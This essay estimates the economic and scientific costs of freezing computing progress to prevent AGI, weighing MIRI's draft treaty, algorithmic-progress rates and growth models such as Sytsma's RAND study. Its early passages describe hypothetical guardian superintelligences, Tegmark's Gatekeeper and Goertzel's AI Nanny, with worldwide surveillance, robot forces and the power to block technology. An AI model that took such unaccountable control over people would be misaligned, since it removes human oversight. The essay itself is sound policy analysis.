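# The economic and scientific costs of freezing computing progress to block AGI

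## What would a regime that blocks AGI have to freeze?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies want to build both, and some researchers think that succeeding with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. A few of these researchers have proposed lasting arrangements, or blocking regimes, to stop anyone from building either. A group of governments or a machine could enforce such a regime.

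AGI is hard to block separately because it relies on much of the same technology as ordinary computing. Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. A model becomes more able when developers use more FLOP on it, or when they find better methods and better data. Better chips make FLOP cheaper, and better algorithms need fewer FLOP to reach the same ability. A regime therefore has to hold back both chips and algorithms to keep AI below some level of ability. Hospitals, laboratories and businesses use the same chips and many of the same methods, so the harm to them depends on how much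 of computing the regime has to restrict.

### A machine as guardian

One family of proposals relies on a guardian superintelligence with the limited task of preventing catastrophes, including the creation of rivals. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one of them, "Gatekeeper", people build a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent a second one while interfering as little as necessary. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, and cyborgs exist, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

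Stagnation is a slightly surprising result of the least possible interference. It plausibly happens because the limit on interference restricts the Gatekeeper's methods but not what it must prevent. Faster hardware, cleverer software tools and enhanced human minds all bring a rival closer, so the Gatekeeper has to block a growing share of technology, however gently it does so. Tegmark was imagining possible futures, though, and his scenario does not estimate how much growth or science would be lost.

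The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a fuller specification in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He described a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its builders would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals, and cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

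Goertzel doubts that people can halt technology, since a country that stopped would give its competitors an opening, and he thinks regulators are too slow to block only the dangerous parts. Meanwhile, doing great damage takes less and less money and skill. He argues that a mildly superhuman overseer would be easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it rewrites itself, and would give people time to work on that harder problem. He also thinks permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable, so his AI Nanny would have an end date. His journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would permanently prevent the Singularity (runaway technological change driven by superhuman AI).

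The main objection is that a safe Nanny may be no easier to program than a friendly superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that it would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel partly concedes this. He calls specifying the Nanny's goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he proposes instructing the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misread them.

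Nobody can estimate what a Nanny AI would cost, because the order to prevent threatening technologies has no fixed scope and the Nanny itself would decide what falls under it. If it could recognise dangerous projects directly, it might leave the rest of computing alone, and Goertzel's version would also be curing diseases. But it might just as well ban most of semiconductor engineering. A regime with written rules is therefore a better place to start.

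### A treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built by present methods would likely cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article, with the United States and China leading a coalition that other states would join. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

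The draft's central measure is a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would first have to show its code and data to an international technical body, and on-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP for any model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24, and many of them have public weights, so they cannot be recalled. The post-training cap is meant to limit how much people can improve them.

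These limits are strict by existing standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier when the draft came out, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a training run at the 10^24 cap would cost around a million dollars. A commenter on that post noted that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP and that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model at 10^26. Those laws attach duties to models above their thresholds, whereas MIRI's draft would ban models above a cap that is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI set the cap this low because nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would need. It calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 is too few with the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

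A cap on training would do little if people could hide the chips. The draft therefore also limits unregistered hardware, which it measures in H100-equivalents (the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip). Within 120 days, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be registered and housed in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small group running an unregistered cluster of that size at half its theoretical speed could reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

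Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways to fabricate them. Member states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the technical body puts in the banned category. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal, and monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

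People could keep using existing models, including the 2025 versions of ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues considered having the world shut down or destroy its AI chips, which would give more warning because a cheating state would have to rebuild an industry before it could build a superintelligence. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth the loss. Under their proposal, however, owners must power off any chip if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. The governing council may also limit annual production to replacing ageing chips and modestly expanding the supply for approved uses.

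Scher and colleagues could leave inference mostly alone because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They add that if a model capable of automating AI development already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Developers have released much more capable models since then, so governments negotiating such a treaty would have to reassess what existing models can do before promising that everything already built can keep running.

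### Four depths of freeze

The draft covers four layers of computing, which differ greatly in what freezing them would cost and whom it would affect.

| Depth of freeze | What stops | What carries on | Position of the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on frontier training | Training runs above a FLOP limit | Smaller runs, existing models, research, chipmaking | Included, at 10^24 FLOP |
| Ban on algorithm research | Work on methods that make general-purpose AI abler or cheaper to train | Use of known methods; narrow applications | Included |
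| Hardware freeze | Designing or making better AI chips | Use of existing chips, and further copies of them | Included for research and design; production of existing types continues |
| Limits on general computing | Free sale, ownership or improvement of ordinary computers | Whatever the authorities license | Left out; its drafters want to avoid it |

The number of people a regime would have to monitor grows quickly as restrictions extend from frontier AI research to hardware and general computing. Scher and colleagues count around 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The companies most important to AI hardware employ around a million people, though only a small part of them are core technical staff. Limits on general computing would reach nearly everyone who owns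 a computer.

The boundary between a hardware freeze and limits on general computing is also less firm than the table suggests. The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and its definition may include hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring the factories would have small side effects, because current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits. That seems right for finished products, but fabrication research is harder to restrict separately. Some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on improving them would slow progress on both.

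Tegmark's list includes human-run regimes at both ends of this range. In "1984", a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently curtails progress toward superintelligence, which is roughly an algorithm ban with brutal enforcement. In "Reversion", society gives up modern technology in the style of the Amish. MIRI's draft is far from both scenarios and is clearly intended to stay that way.

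### Why a shallow freeze tends to deepen

A government worried about costs would prefer to cap only frontier training, because few organisations train at that scale and everyone else could carry on as before. But algorithmic progress would weaken the cap over time, as better methods let developers train a model of a given ability with fewer FLOP. Scher and colleagues take their rate of progress from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the FLOP needed for a given ability fall about threefold each year.

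Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and allows research to continue. At the start, an unregistered cluster needs 730 days to train a model with the forbidden level of ability. A year later, the same ability takes a third of the FLOP, so the cluster needs 243 days. After two years it needs 81. To keep the wait at 730 days, the authorities would have to shrink the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about 2.5 years (log 16 / log 3).

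The FLOP limits shrink in the same way. At a factor of three per year, the hundredfold reduction from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP takes about 4.2 years. By then, training a model with the ability that the treaty set out to forbid takes 10^22 FLOP, which anyone may use without telling the authorities. An unregistered cluster could train it in a week.

One H100 is still expensive, but according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, it has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At a threefold annual fall, that gap closes in another one to two years. A treaty that initially monitored data centres would therefore extend to home computers three and a half to four and a half years after it took effect, without anyone having decided to include them.

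Those figures assume that the cap starts exactly at the edge of danger. Scher and colleagues set it lower to leave a buffer, which lets a regulator wait before tightening it. But progress also uses up the buffer before the treaty starts. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after its post on the thresholds. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods, which is in the range of DeepSeek-R1 or somewhat above it.

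The threefold rate may well be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Its statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then predicts scores from the gap between the two, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, the institute behind most of this work, then compared the growth in ability with the FLOP used to train each model to separate the effect of better software from that of bigger training runs. Its article on the results, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates that reaching the same ability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate the 16-chip limit falls to one chip in about 1.5 years, and the 10^24 cap falls to 10^22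 in about 2.6.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Its range across families of models is 2 to 50 times a year, and other methods in the same work gave central values of 10 and 20. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an opinion piece by one of the researchers involved, estimates roughly 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy. Other estimates are both lower and higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that cluster around three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases the figure in its title on a fit to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

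| Annual fall in FLOP needed | Where the rate comes from | 16 chips must shrink to one after | 10^24 FLOP must shrink to 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the range around the sixfold estimate | 4.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Best guess in Epoch AI's opinion piece | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
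| 60× | MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ so much because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show a long trend. Some methods also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that, after correcting for this assumption, progress could be up to nine times slower than one of Epoch's estimates. Companies also tune models to do well on tests, which inflates the estimated rate. On the other hand, the estimates largely miss improvements in post-training, where much recent effort has gone.

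Part of the measured fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of the compute. Distillation lets developers copy an existing ability with little compute, but it doesn't give anyone an ability that no model had before. Regulators can therefore discount some of the fall if they only want to prevent a first superintelligence, but not if they also want to keep today's strongest abilities out of private hands. MIRI would rather keep new models below the current frontier as a precaution.

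A better argument for stopping at the training cap is that the cap might slow algorithmic progress by itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design at different scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run: it was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two improvements that grew with scale in this way accounted for most of the total gain they found. If that pattern is general, much algorithmic progress comes from a few inventions that help more as companies train bigger models, and companies that cannot train bigger models would see smaller gains.

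I would not base a treaty on this evidence, and Epoch AI's writer is also cautious. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, but the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23. Ability also rose over the year before the piece appeared without much growth in training compute. He attributes this mainly to better data, which people could keep improving under a cap on FLOP. A training cap would therefore probably slow the shrinkage, but nothing suggests it would end it.

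Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting cap on training needs a ban on the research that undermines it. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but give three reasons for one here. First, the FLOP needed for training falls steadily. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer alone cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the usual rate, and the next jump could come with little warning. Third, approaches other than deep learning, the method behind current AI, might need far less hardware. If the FLOP needed keeps falling, they write, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

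Similar reasoning leads to a hardware freeze. The draft measures clusters by speed, so better chips do not loosen the legal limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but they do make a cluster of the same speed smaller, cheaper, less power-hungry and easier to hide. Ordinary machines also get closer to the limit as consumer hardware improves, while algorithmic progress pushes the limit down. Scher and colleagues therefore say a future authority might have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, which would already extend the freeze into general computing.

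All of this assumes that the amount of compute needed to build dangerous AI starts out large. A commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, would be enough for a superintelligence. No inspectors could enforce a limit that low, and the commenter advised planning around never having to.

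## How much economic growth would a freeze cost?

A deep freeze on computing progress would give up some of the economic growth that comes from yearly improvements in chips and software. Any freeze that blocked AGI would give up whatever growth AGI might bring. Decades of data suggest that ordinary computing adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth in normal times and more in a boom. For AGI, economists have only models, whose results range from modest gains to growth many times faster than today's.

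### What ordinary computing adds

Economists usually measure the contribution of a technology through growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into parts:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + total factor productivity growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the other two terms, and it is economists' usual measure of technical progress. Suppose capital earns 35% of income and grows 3% a year, while labour earns 65% and grows 0.7%. Together they contribute about 1.5 percentage points of growth. If output grows 2.4%, the other 0.9 points are total factor productivity growth.

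In growth accounting, computing contributes to every term except labour. Companies that make chips and computers become more efficient, which raises total factor productivity directly. Other companies buy the cheaper machines and software, which adds to capital. Some of them also reorganise their work around computers and produce more with the same staff and equipment. That last effect is hard to attribute to computing because it is counted in the same remainder as every other improvement in the economy.

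In the late 1990s, the best years for computing, the US economy grew about 4.3% a year. Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed more than 1.4 percentage points of that, about a third, to more efficient computer manufacturing and to other businesses' spending on hardware and software. These figures come from *The End of Moore's Law* (2020), a post on the investor blog The Irrelevant Investor that relays a Barron's article on the study. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite an estimate that information technology has produced a third of US productivity gains since 1974.

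A third of productivity growth amounts to less now, because productivity grows more slowly. The economist Robert Gordon estimated that US total factor productivity grew 1.69% a year from 1999 to 2004, 0.61% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 0.48% a year from 2009 to 2014, MarketWatch reported. Growth may have slowed partly because computers had already reached most of the places where they were useful. Azar, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposes that productivity rose while electronics became small enough to go into more products, and that its growth slowed as other industries became saturated with them. If he is right, a freeze on ordinary computers would cost less today than it would have in 1995.

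Improvement in general-purpose processors has also slowed. Thompson and Spanuth report that these processors improved 48% a year at the peak but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Over ten years, the faster rate would make processors 50 times better and the slower one about twice as good. Specialized chips, such as the graphics processors that train AI models, have kept improving much faster. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that one deep-learning task ran more than 35 times faster on a graphics processor than on a general-purpose one. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore freeze the part of computing hardware with the most room left to improve.

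A ban on better AI chips could slow ordinary processors too. Chip companies pay for each generation of factories out of sales. Thompson and Spanuth describe how, when progress slows, customers replace their machines less often, which makes the next factory harder to finance and can slow progress further. The industry put the cost of a new leading-edge factory at roughly $7 billion in 2017, and chipmakers joke that the cost doubles every four years. Without the customers who want the best AI chips, everyone else would have to pay for the factories, although they would also have more production capacity available to them.

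### How a few tenths of a point add up

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, puts current US total factor productivity growth at about 0.9% a year. If progress in computing still accounts for a third of that, freezing it would lower annual growth by 0.3 percentage points. On Sytsma's figures, output per person should grow about 1.2% a year, and losing a third of that would lower its growth by 0.4 points. The table assumes that the economy would otherwise grow 1.8% a year, roughly the Congressional Budget Office's projection for the United States to 2045.

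| Growth lost each year | What a loss of this size corresponds to | Output missing after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | What AI adds when used only as a tool, in Sytsma's model | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 points | A third of total factor productivity growth | 2.9% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| 0.4 points | A third of growth in output per person | 3.9% | 7.6% | 17.9% |
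| 1.0 point | A weaker version of the late-1990s boom | 9.4% | 17.9% | 39.0% |
| 1.4 points | Computing's contribution in the late 1990s | 12.9% | 24.2% | 50.0% |

Sytsma's dollar figures imply a US economy of roughly $27 trillion. Starting from that size, losing 0.3 points of annual growth would reduce output by about $80 billion in the first year and $2.2 trillion in the twentieth. Voters would hardly notice the early losses, but a freeze lasting two generations would leave the country about a seventh poorer than it could have been.

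These estimates are rough and could be too high or too low. Growth accounting divides past growth among its sources, but it doesn't show how much growth there would have been without better computers. Companies would have put some of the money into other things and got some growth from those, so the method probably overstates the loss. But it also leaves much of what companies gain by reorganising around computers in the unexplained remainder, which lowers the estimate. Those gains take time to arrive. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that companies waited about five years for the full benefit of their spending on information technology, while managers learned to use it. A freeze would not take away the gains still coming from machines that companies already own, so its cost would build up over several years.

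The scope of the freeze matters even more. A cap on frontier training would barely affect ordinary computing, so most of the 0.3 points would remain. A freeze on AI chips would eliminate an unknown share of them. Only limits on general computing would put all of them at risk.

### The experiment that Intel ran by accident

Something close to a partial hardware freeze has already happened. In spring 2002 Intel predicted that its processors would eventually run at 10 GHz, or ten billion cycles a second. Less than two years later its engineers could not keep a 4 GHz chip cool enough, and Intel delayed and then cancelled the chip. From 2005 it sold chips with several processors, or cores, and speeds have stayed between 3 and 4 GHz.

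Until then, companies' software had sped up automatically whenever they bought a new computer. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them, and most programs were written to do one thing at a time. How much a company gained from new computers therefore depended on which programs it used. DreamWorks, the studio behind the *Shrek* films, went several years without faster processors, then rewrote much of its animation code and got a 70% overall improvement. *What 'Shrek' has to do with Moore's Law and the US growth* (Pethokoukis, 2022) recounts this example from the work of Neil Thompson, an innovation scholar at MIT.

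Thompson used the switch to measure how much companies depend on better chips. An early version of his study, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, combines accounts of Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007 with a commercial survey of the software used at 6,600 workplaces. He asked about 300 computer scientists how well each kind of software could divide its work, and roughly a fifth replied. He gave each workplace the average score of its software, then compared how productivity growth changed after the switch in high-scoring and low-scoring workplaces.

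Before 2005, firms with high and low scores had similar productivity levels and growth. Afterwards, productivity grew faster at firms whose software could use several cores. By 2007, total factor productivity was growing 0.75 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in the score. Over the whole period, productivity grew 2.5 percentage points more in the top third of firms than in the bottom third, and all of that gap opened after multicore chips arrived.

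Thompson marked this draft as preliminary, so its exact numbers are uncertain. The later version's abstract, reproduced in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), has the same conclusion, that firms whose software was poorly suited to the switch gained much less from later chips. The study's design is quite convincing, because the switch surprised even Intel and the two groups looked alike beforehand. The measurements are weaker, because only about 35% of the sample had complete enough accounts and the score doesn't account for how much a firm uses each program or how important the program is to the business.

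The 2.5-point figure could overstate or understate the cost of a hardware freeze. Thompson compared firms with each other, and some of the winners' gains may have come at the losers' expense, in which case the whole economy lost less. But he treats his estimate as a lower bound on the value of chip progress, because even the losers got chips with more memory and other improvements, which a hardware freeze would also stop.

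DreamWorks's experience is probably the best guide to the effects of a freeze. When new hardware stopped making its software faster automatically, the company paid programmers to get more speed from the hardware it already had. Companies under a hardware freeze would do the same, and for ordinary software this would recover part of the loss for some years. But a regime that also banned research on more efficient AI methods would block this response for general-purpose AI.

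### Would pausing AI be like pausing electricity in 1880?

Matthew Barnett, who opposes an AI pause, thinks that estimates based on today's economy understate how much growth a pause would prevent. He argues that AI able to replace human workers would raise growth rates by a factor of ten or more, so AI would soon be the source of nearly all growth. On this view, pausing AI now would be like pausing work in 1880 on electricity, a single technology that most later progress depended on.

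The comparison is right about timing. Growth accounting in 1880 would have found next to nothing for electricity, because Thomas Edison had not yet opened his first central power station in New York. In Gordon's estimates, total factor productivity grew fastest from 1920 to 1970, at 2.03% a year. An estimate of the cost of a ban in its first decade would have missed nearly all of the loss. AI's small contribution to growth so far is therefore weak evidence that the cost of a freeze would stay low.

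A pause might stop less growth than Barnett suggests. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep running existing models on existing chips and build new businesses around them. In the electricity comparison, everyone could have kept copying the generators and lamps of 1880, but nobody could have designed better ones. That would still have been a disaster, since practical electric motors for factories came later. But if AI today is more like electricity in 1920, the main inventions already exist and much of the remaining gain would come from spreading them. One of Barnett's critics expects growth above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, mostly because companies would put existing models into robots. Barnett doubts this, partly because a limit on chips would also make robots more expensive to train.

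Electricity also may not be a typical case. *General Purpose Technologies* compares the electricity and information technology eras in the United States. It finds that electricity spread more widely, while information technology looks more revolutionary but came with a worse productivity slowdown.

Barnett's conclusion mostly depends on his claim about growth, and the history of electricity doesn't support a claim that large. Electricity made workers more productive without generally replacing them, and even with many other inventions contributing, productivity growth peaked at around 2% a year. If AI had a similar effect, a freeze might lower annual growth by about one percentage point at the peak. For growth to rise tenfold, AI would have to let people manufacture workers, which electricity never did.

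### What Sytsma's model does

Sytsma's model separates AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them by comparing two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as a human and can copy themselves. Both worlds start from the same conditions in 2025, including population, stock of machines and level of technology.

Output in Tool World depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and human workers *L*:

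*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World adds a term for the number of AI agents, *N*, multiplied by ω, the number of human workers that one agent is worth:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × [*A* × (*L* + ω*N*)]^0.65

If the agents did as much work as the human workforce, the term in round brackets would double, and output would rise by 57% (2^0.65) even with no extra machines. If they did nine times as much work as humans, output would be about 4.5 times as large. Tool World has no comparable way to expand, because human populations grow by well under 1% a year.

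The number of agents depends on how much computing is available. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on AI hardware, and the price of computing falls 15% a year. A conversion factor, χ, sets how many agents a given amount of hardware can run. An agent needs between about 100 petaFLOP-days (8.6 × 10^21 FLOP) and a thousand times that amount. The lower figure is close to a year of full-time work by a human brain, on the estimate that Sytsma uses. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents also help to make more agents, and the number that each unit of hardware can run then rises as computing gets cheaper.

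AI also affects research. New ideas raise *A*, but they get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so constant progress requires ever more researchers. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher as productive as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers without it. In Agent World, AI researchers work on their own, and each is as productive as 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045 and drew the uncertain ones at random from their ranges each time. The results, with a version of the economy that has no AI for comparison, were:

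| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, output in Agent World was 3.55 times that of Tool World by 2045. This average doesn't describe a typical run, though it is the figure people are most likely to quote as the cost of blocking AGI. Growth of 4.6% instead of 2.0% for 20 years gives a ratio of (1.046 / 1.020)^20, or about 1.65, and even the mean growth rates give only about 2.1. The rest comes from a small number of runs with explosive growth. Sytsma reports some runs in which Agent World was several orders of magnitude larger, and in a set of 1,000, a single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1.0 to the average.

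Even in the typical result, the economy is 65% bigger after 20 years, far beyond anything in the table of ordinary computing losses. But a government estimating what it would probably give up should start from 1.65, because the 3.55 average depends heavily on a few runs that Sytsma himself calls potentially implausible.

Those runs depend on inputs with very little evidence behind them. The growth gap was most sensitive to χ and to the share of output that society spends on AI hardware. Sytsma calls his range for χ highly speculative and his ranges for self-copying pure speculation. The large gains also depend on agents taking over research almost completely. When agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When they made up 90% or more, different passages of Sytsma's report put the annual growth advantage by 2045 at more than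 15, 25 or 30 percentage points.

### What the RAND figures do and don't price

Sytsma also calculated how much extra value Tool World would need, from safety or anything else the model leaves out, to be as good a choice as Agent World. He assumed a planner who discounts future output by 8% a year. A planner who hardly minds risk would need the equivalent of 23% more output throughout Tool World, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A planner who strongly dislikes risk would need 10%, or 1.2 times GDP. These multiples of GDP are the model's total cost of blocking AGI over the whole period to 2045, not an annual cost.

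That is surprisingly little next to a ratio of 3.55. Most of the extra output in Agent World arrives late, and at a discount rate of 8%, a dollar in 2045 counts for 21 cents today. At 3% it would count for 55 cents. A planner who dislikes risk also gives little weight to the few runs with extreme wealth. The calculation also stops in 2045, when the gap between the two economies is growing fastest. When Sytsma let the gap in growth continue beyond that year, the necessary benefits rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

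The report's median estimate is that reaching takeoff, the point at which agents can copy themselves, one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. The estimates range from 20% at the 5th percentile to 380% at the 95th. Sytsma converts the median to about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion, for each month. The calculation compares each year's output in Agent World with the next year's, so it also counts growth that would have happened without agents. The same method would give about 20% for an economy growing at an ordinary 2%. If that 20% is excluded, the cost of delaying takeoff by a year is probably nearer 40% of GDP.

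Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, but only by around 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and short of computing power. It may partly result from the model's equations, in which human researchers have AI assistants in Tool World but appear to lose them in Agent World. A real economy with agents could keep its tools as well, so this result is weak support for a freeze.

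More importantly, Agent World assumes that AGI is safe. The agents do what people want, nobody loses control of them, and workers move smoothly into other roles or into leisure. Sytsma acknowledges this and treats his results as an upper bound on the benefits. Supporters of a blocking regime deny that AGI would be safe, and a freeze gives up less growth if some attempts at AGI would end in catastrophe.

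The model also omits an important cost of a hardware freeze, the growth lost from ordinary computing. Neither the price nor the quantity of AI hardware appears in Tool World's equations, so Tool World would grow 2.0% a year even if chips never improved again. If a deep freeze reduced annual growth by 0.3 points, Tool World would grow about 1.7% a year, and the typical gap with Agent World after 20 years would be a factor of about 1.75 instead of 1.65.

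A hardware freeze would do even more damage in Agent World. If computing prices fall 15% a year, the same budget buys about 26 times as much new hardware in 2045 as in 2025. A freeze that stopped chips from getting cheaper would eliminate that gain. It would also eliminate the feedback from self-copying, which in the equations works only through falling prices. In this model, freezing hardware would therefore remove much of the growth from AGI even if someone still managed to build it.

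### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Sytsma's two worlds fall in the middle of a very wide range of forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.10 to 0.16 points of growth a year over a decade, which Sytsma compares with the 0.2 points in Tool World. At the high end, researchers including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have studied explosive growth, in which output accelerates far beyond any historical rate. The higher estimates depend on more assumptions.

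| Forecast | Extra growth per year over a world without AI | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.10 to 0.16 points | AI makes a limited share of work somewhat cheaper |
| Tool World | 0.2 points | AI also speeds up human researchers |
| Agent World, median run | 2.8 points | AI can replace any worker, and the number of agents grows with computing |
| Agent World, mean of all runs | 4.0 points | The same, with a few runs in which agents take over research early |
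| Explosive growth | Ten times today's growth rate or more | Nothing essential stays scarce once AI replaces labour |

Low estimates of AI's effect on growth are easy to reproduce. If AI cuts costs by 20% on 5% of the work in an economy, the total gain is 1%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. The gain is small because most work doesn't change, and it could rise considerably if AI became useful for a larger share of work. A freeze on AI progress would keep that share down, so low estimates based on the AI of 2024 can't show that a freeze would cost little.

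High estimates come from removing the diminishing returns that normally limit investment. In an ordinary economy, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 27% (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27), so each further round of investment adds less output. If companies can also buy workers in the form of AI agents, doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Companies can then invest the extra output in more machines and agents without the returns falling. If AI agents also do research that keeps improving the technology, growth can speed up from year to year. Sytsma's model includes this mechanism, which is why growth explodes in some of its runs.

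The main argument against explosive growth is that some part of the work will stay slow. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that AI could sharply increase innovation but that steps still needing humans might limit growth. William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that an economic singularity, meaning growth without bound, was possible in the long term but not close. Sytsma adds that research needs real experiments, which take time, and that billions of agents would need a lot of electricity. One projection he cites has AI data centres demanding 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

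Thompson's work on processors contains a small example of the same problem. The typical command in the statistics program Stata runs only 2.7 times faster on eight cores than on one, because some steps must wait for others. If those steps explain the whole shortfall, they take up 28% of the single-core running time, and unlimited cores could make the command only about 3.6 times faster.

An economy could behave like this if its tasks all depended on each other. Suppose AI did half of all work for free and all workers moved to the other half. Output could at most double, which would add 3.5% to growth each year if it took 20 years. If AI did 90% of the work, output could rise tenfold, adding 12% a year over the same 20 years. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gains, but the limit is low only if AI leaves a large share of the work to humans. In Agent World, no work depends on humans, because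 Sytsma assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers in every task. He notes that studies of existing AI have mostly found it complementing human labour, which fits Tool World better.

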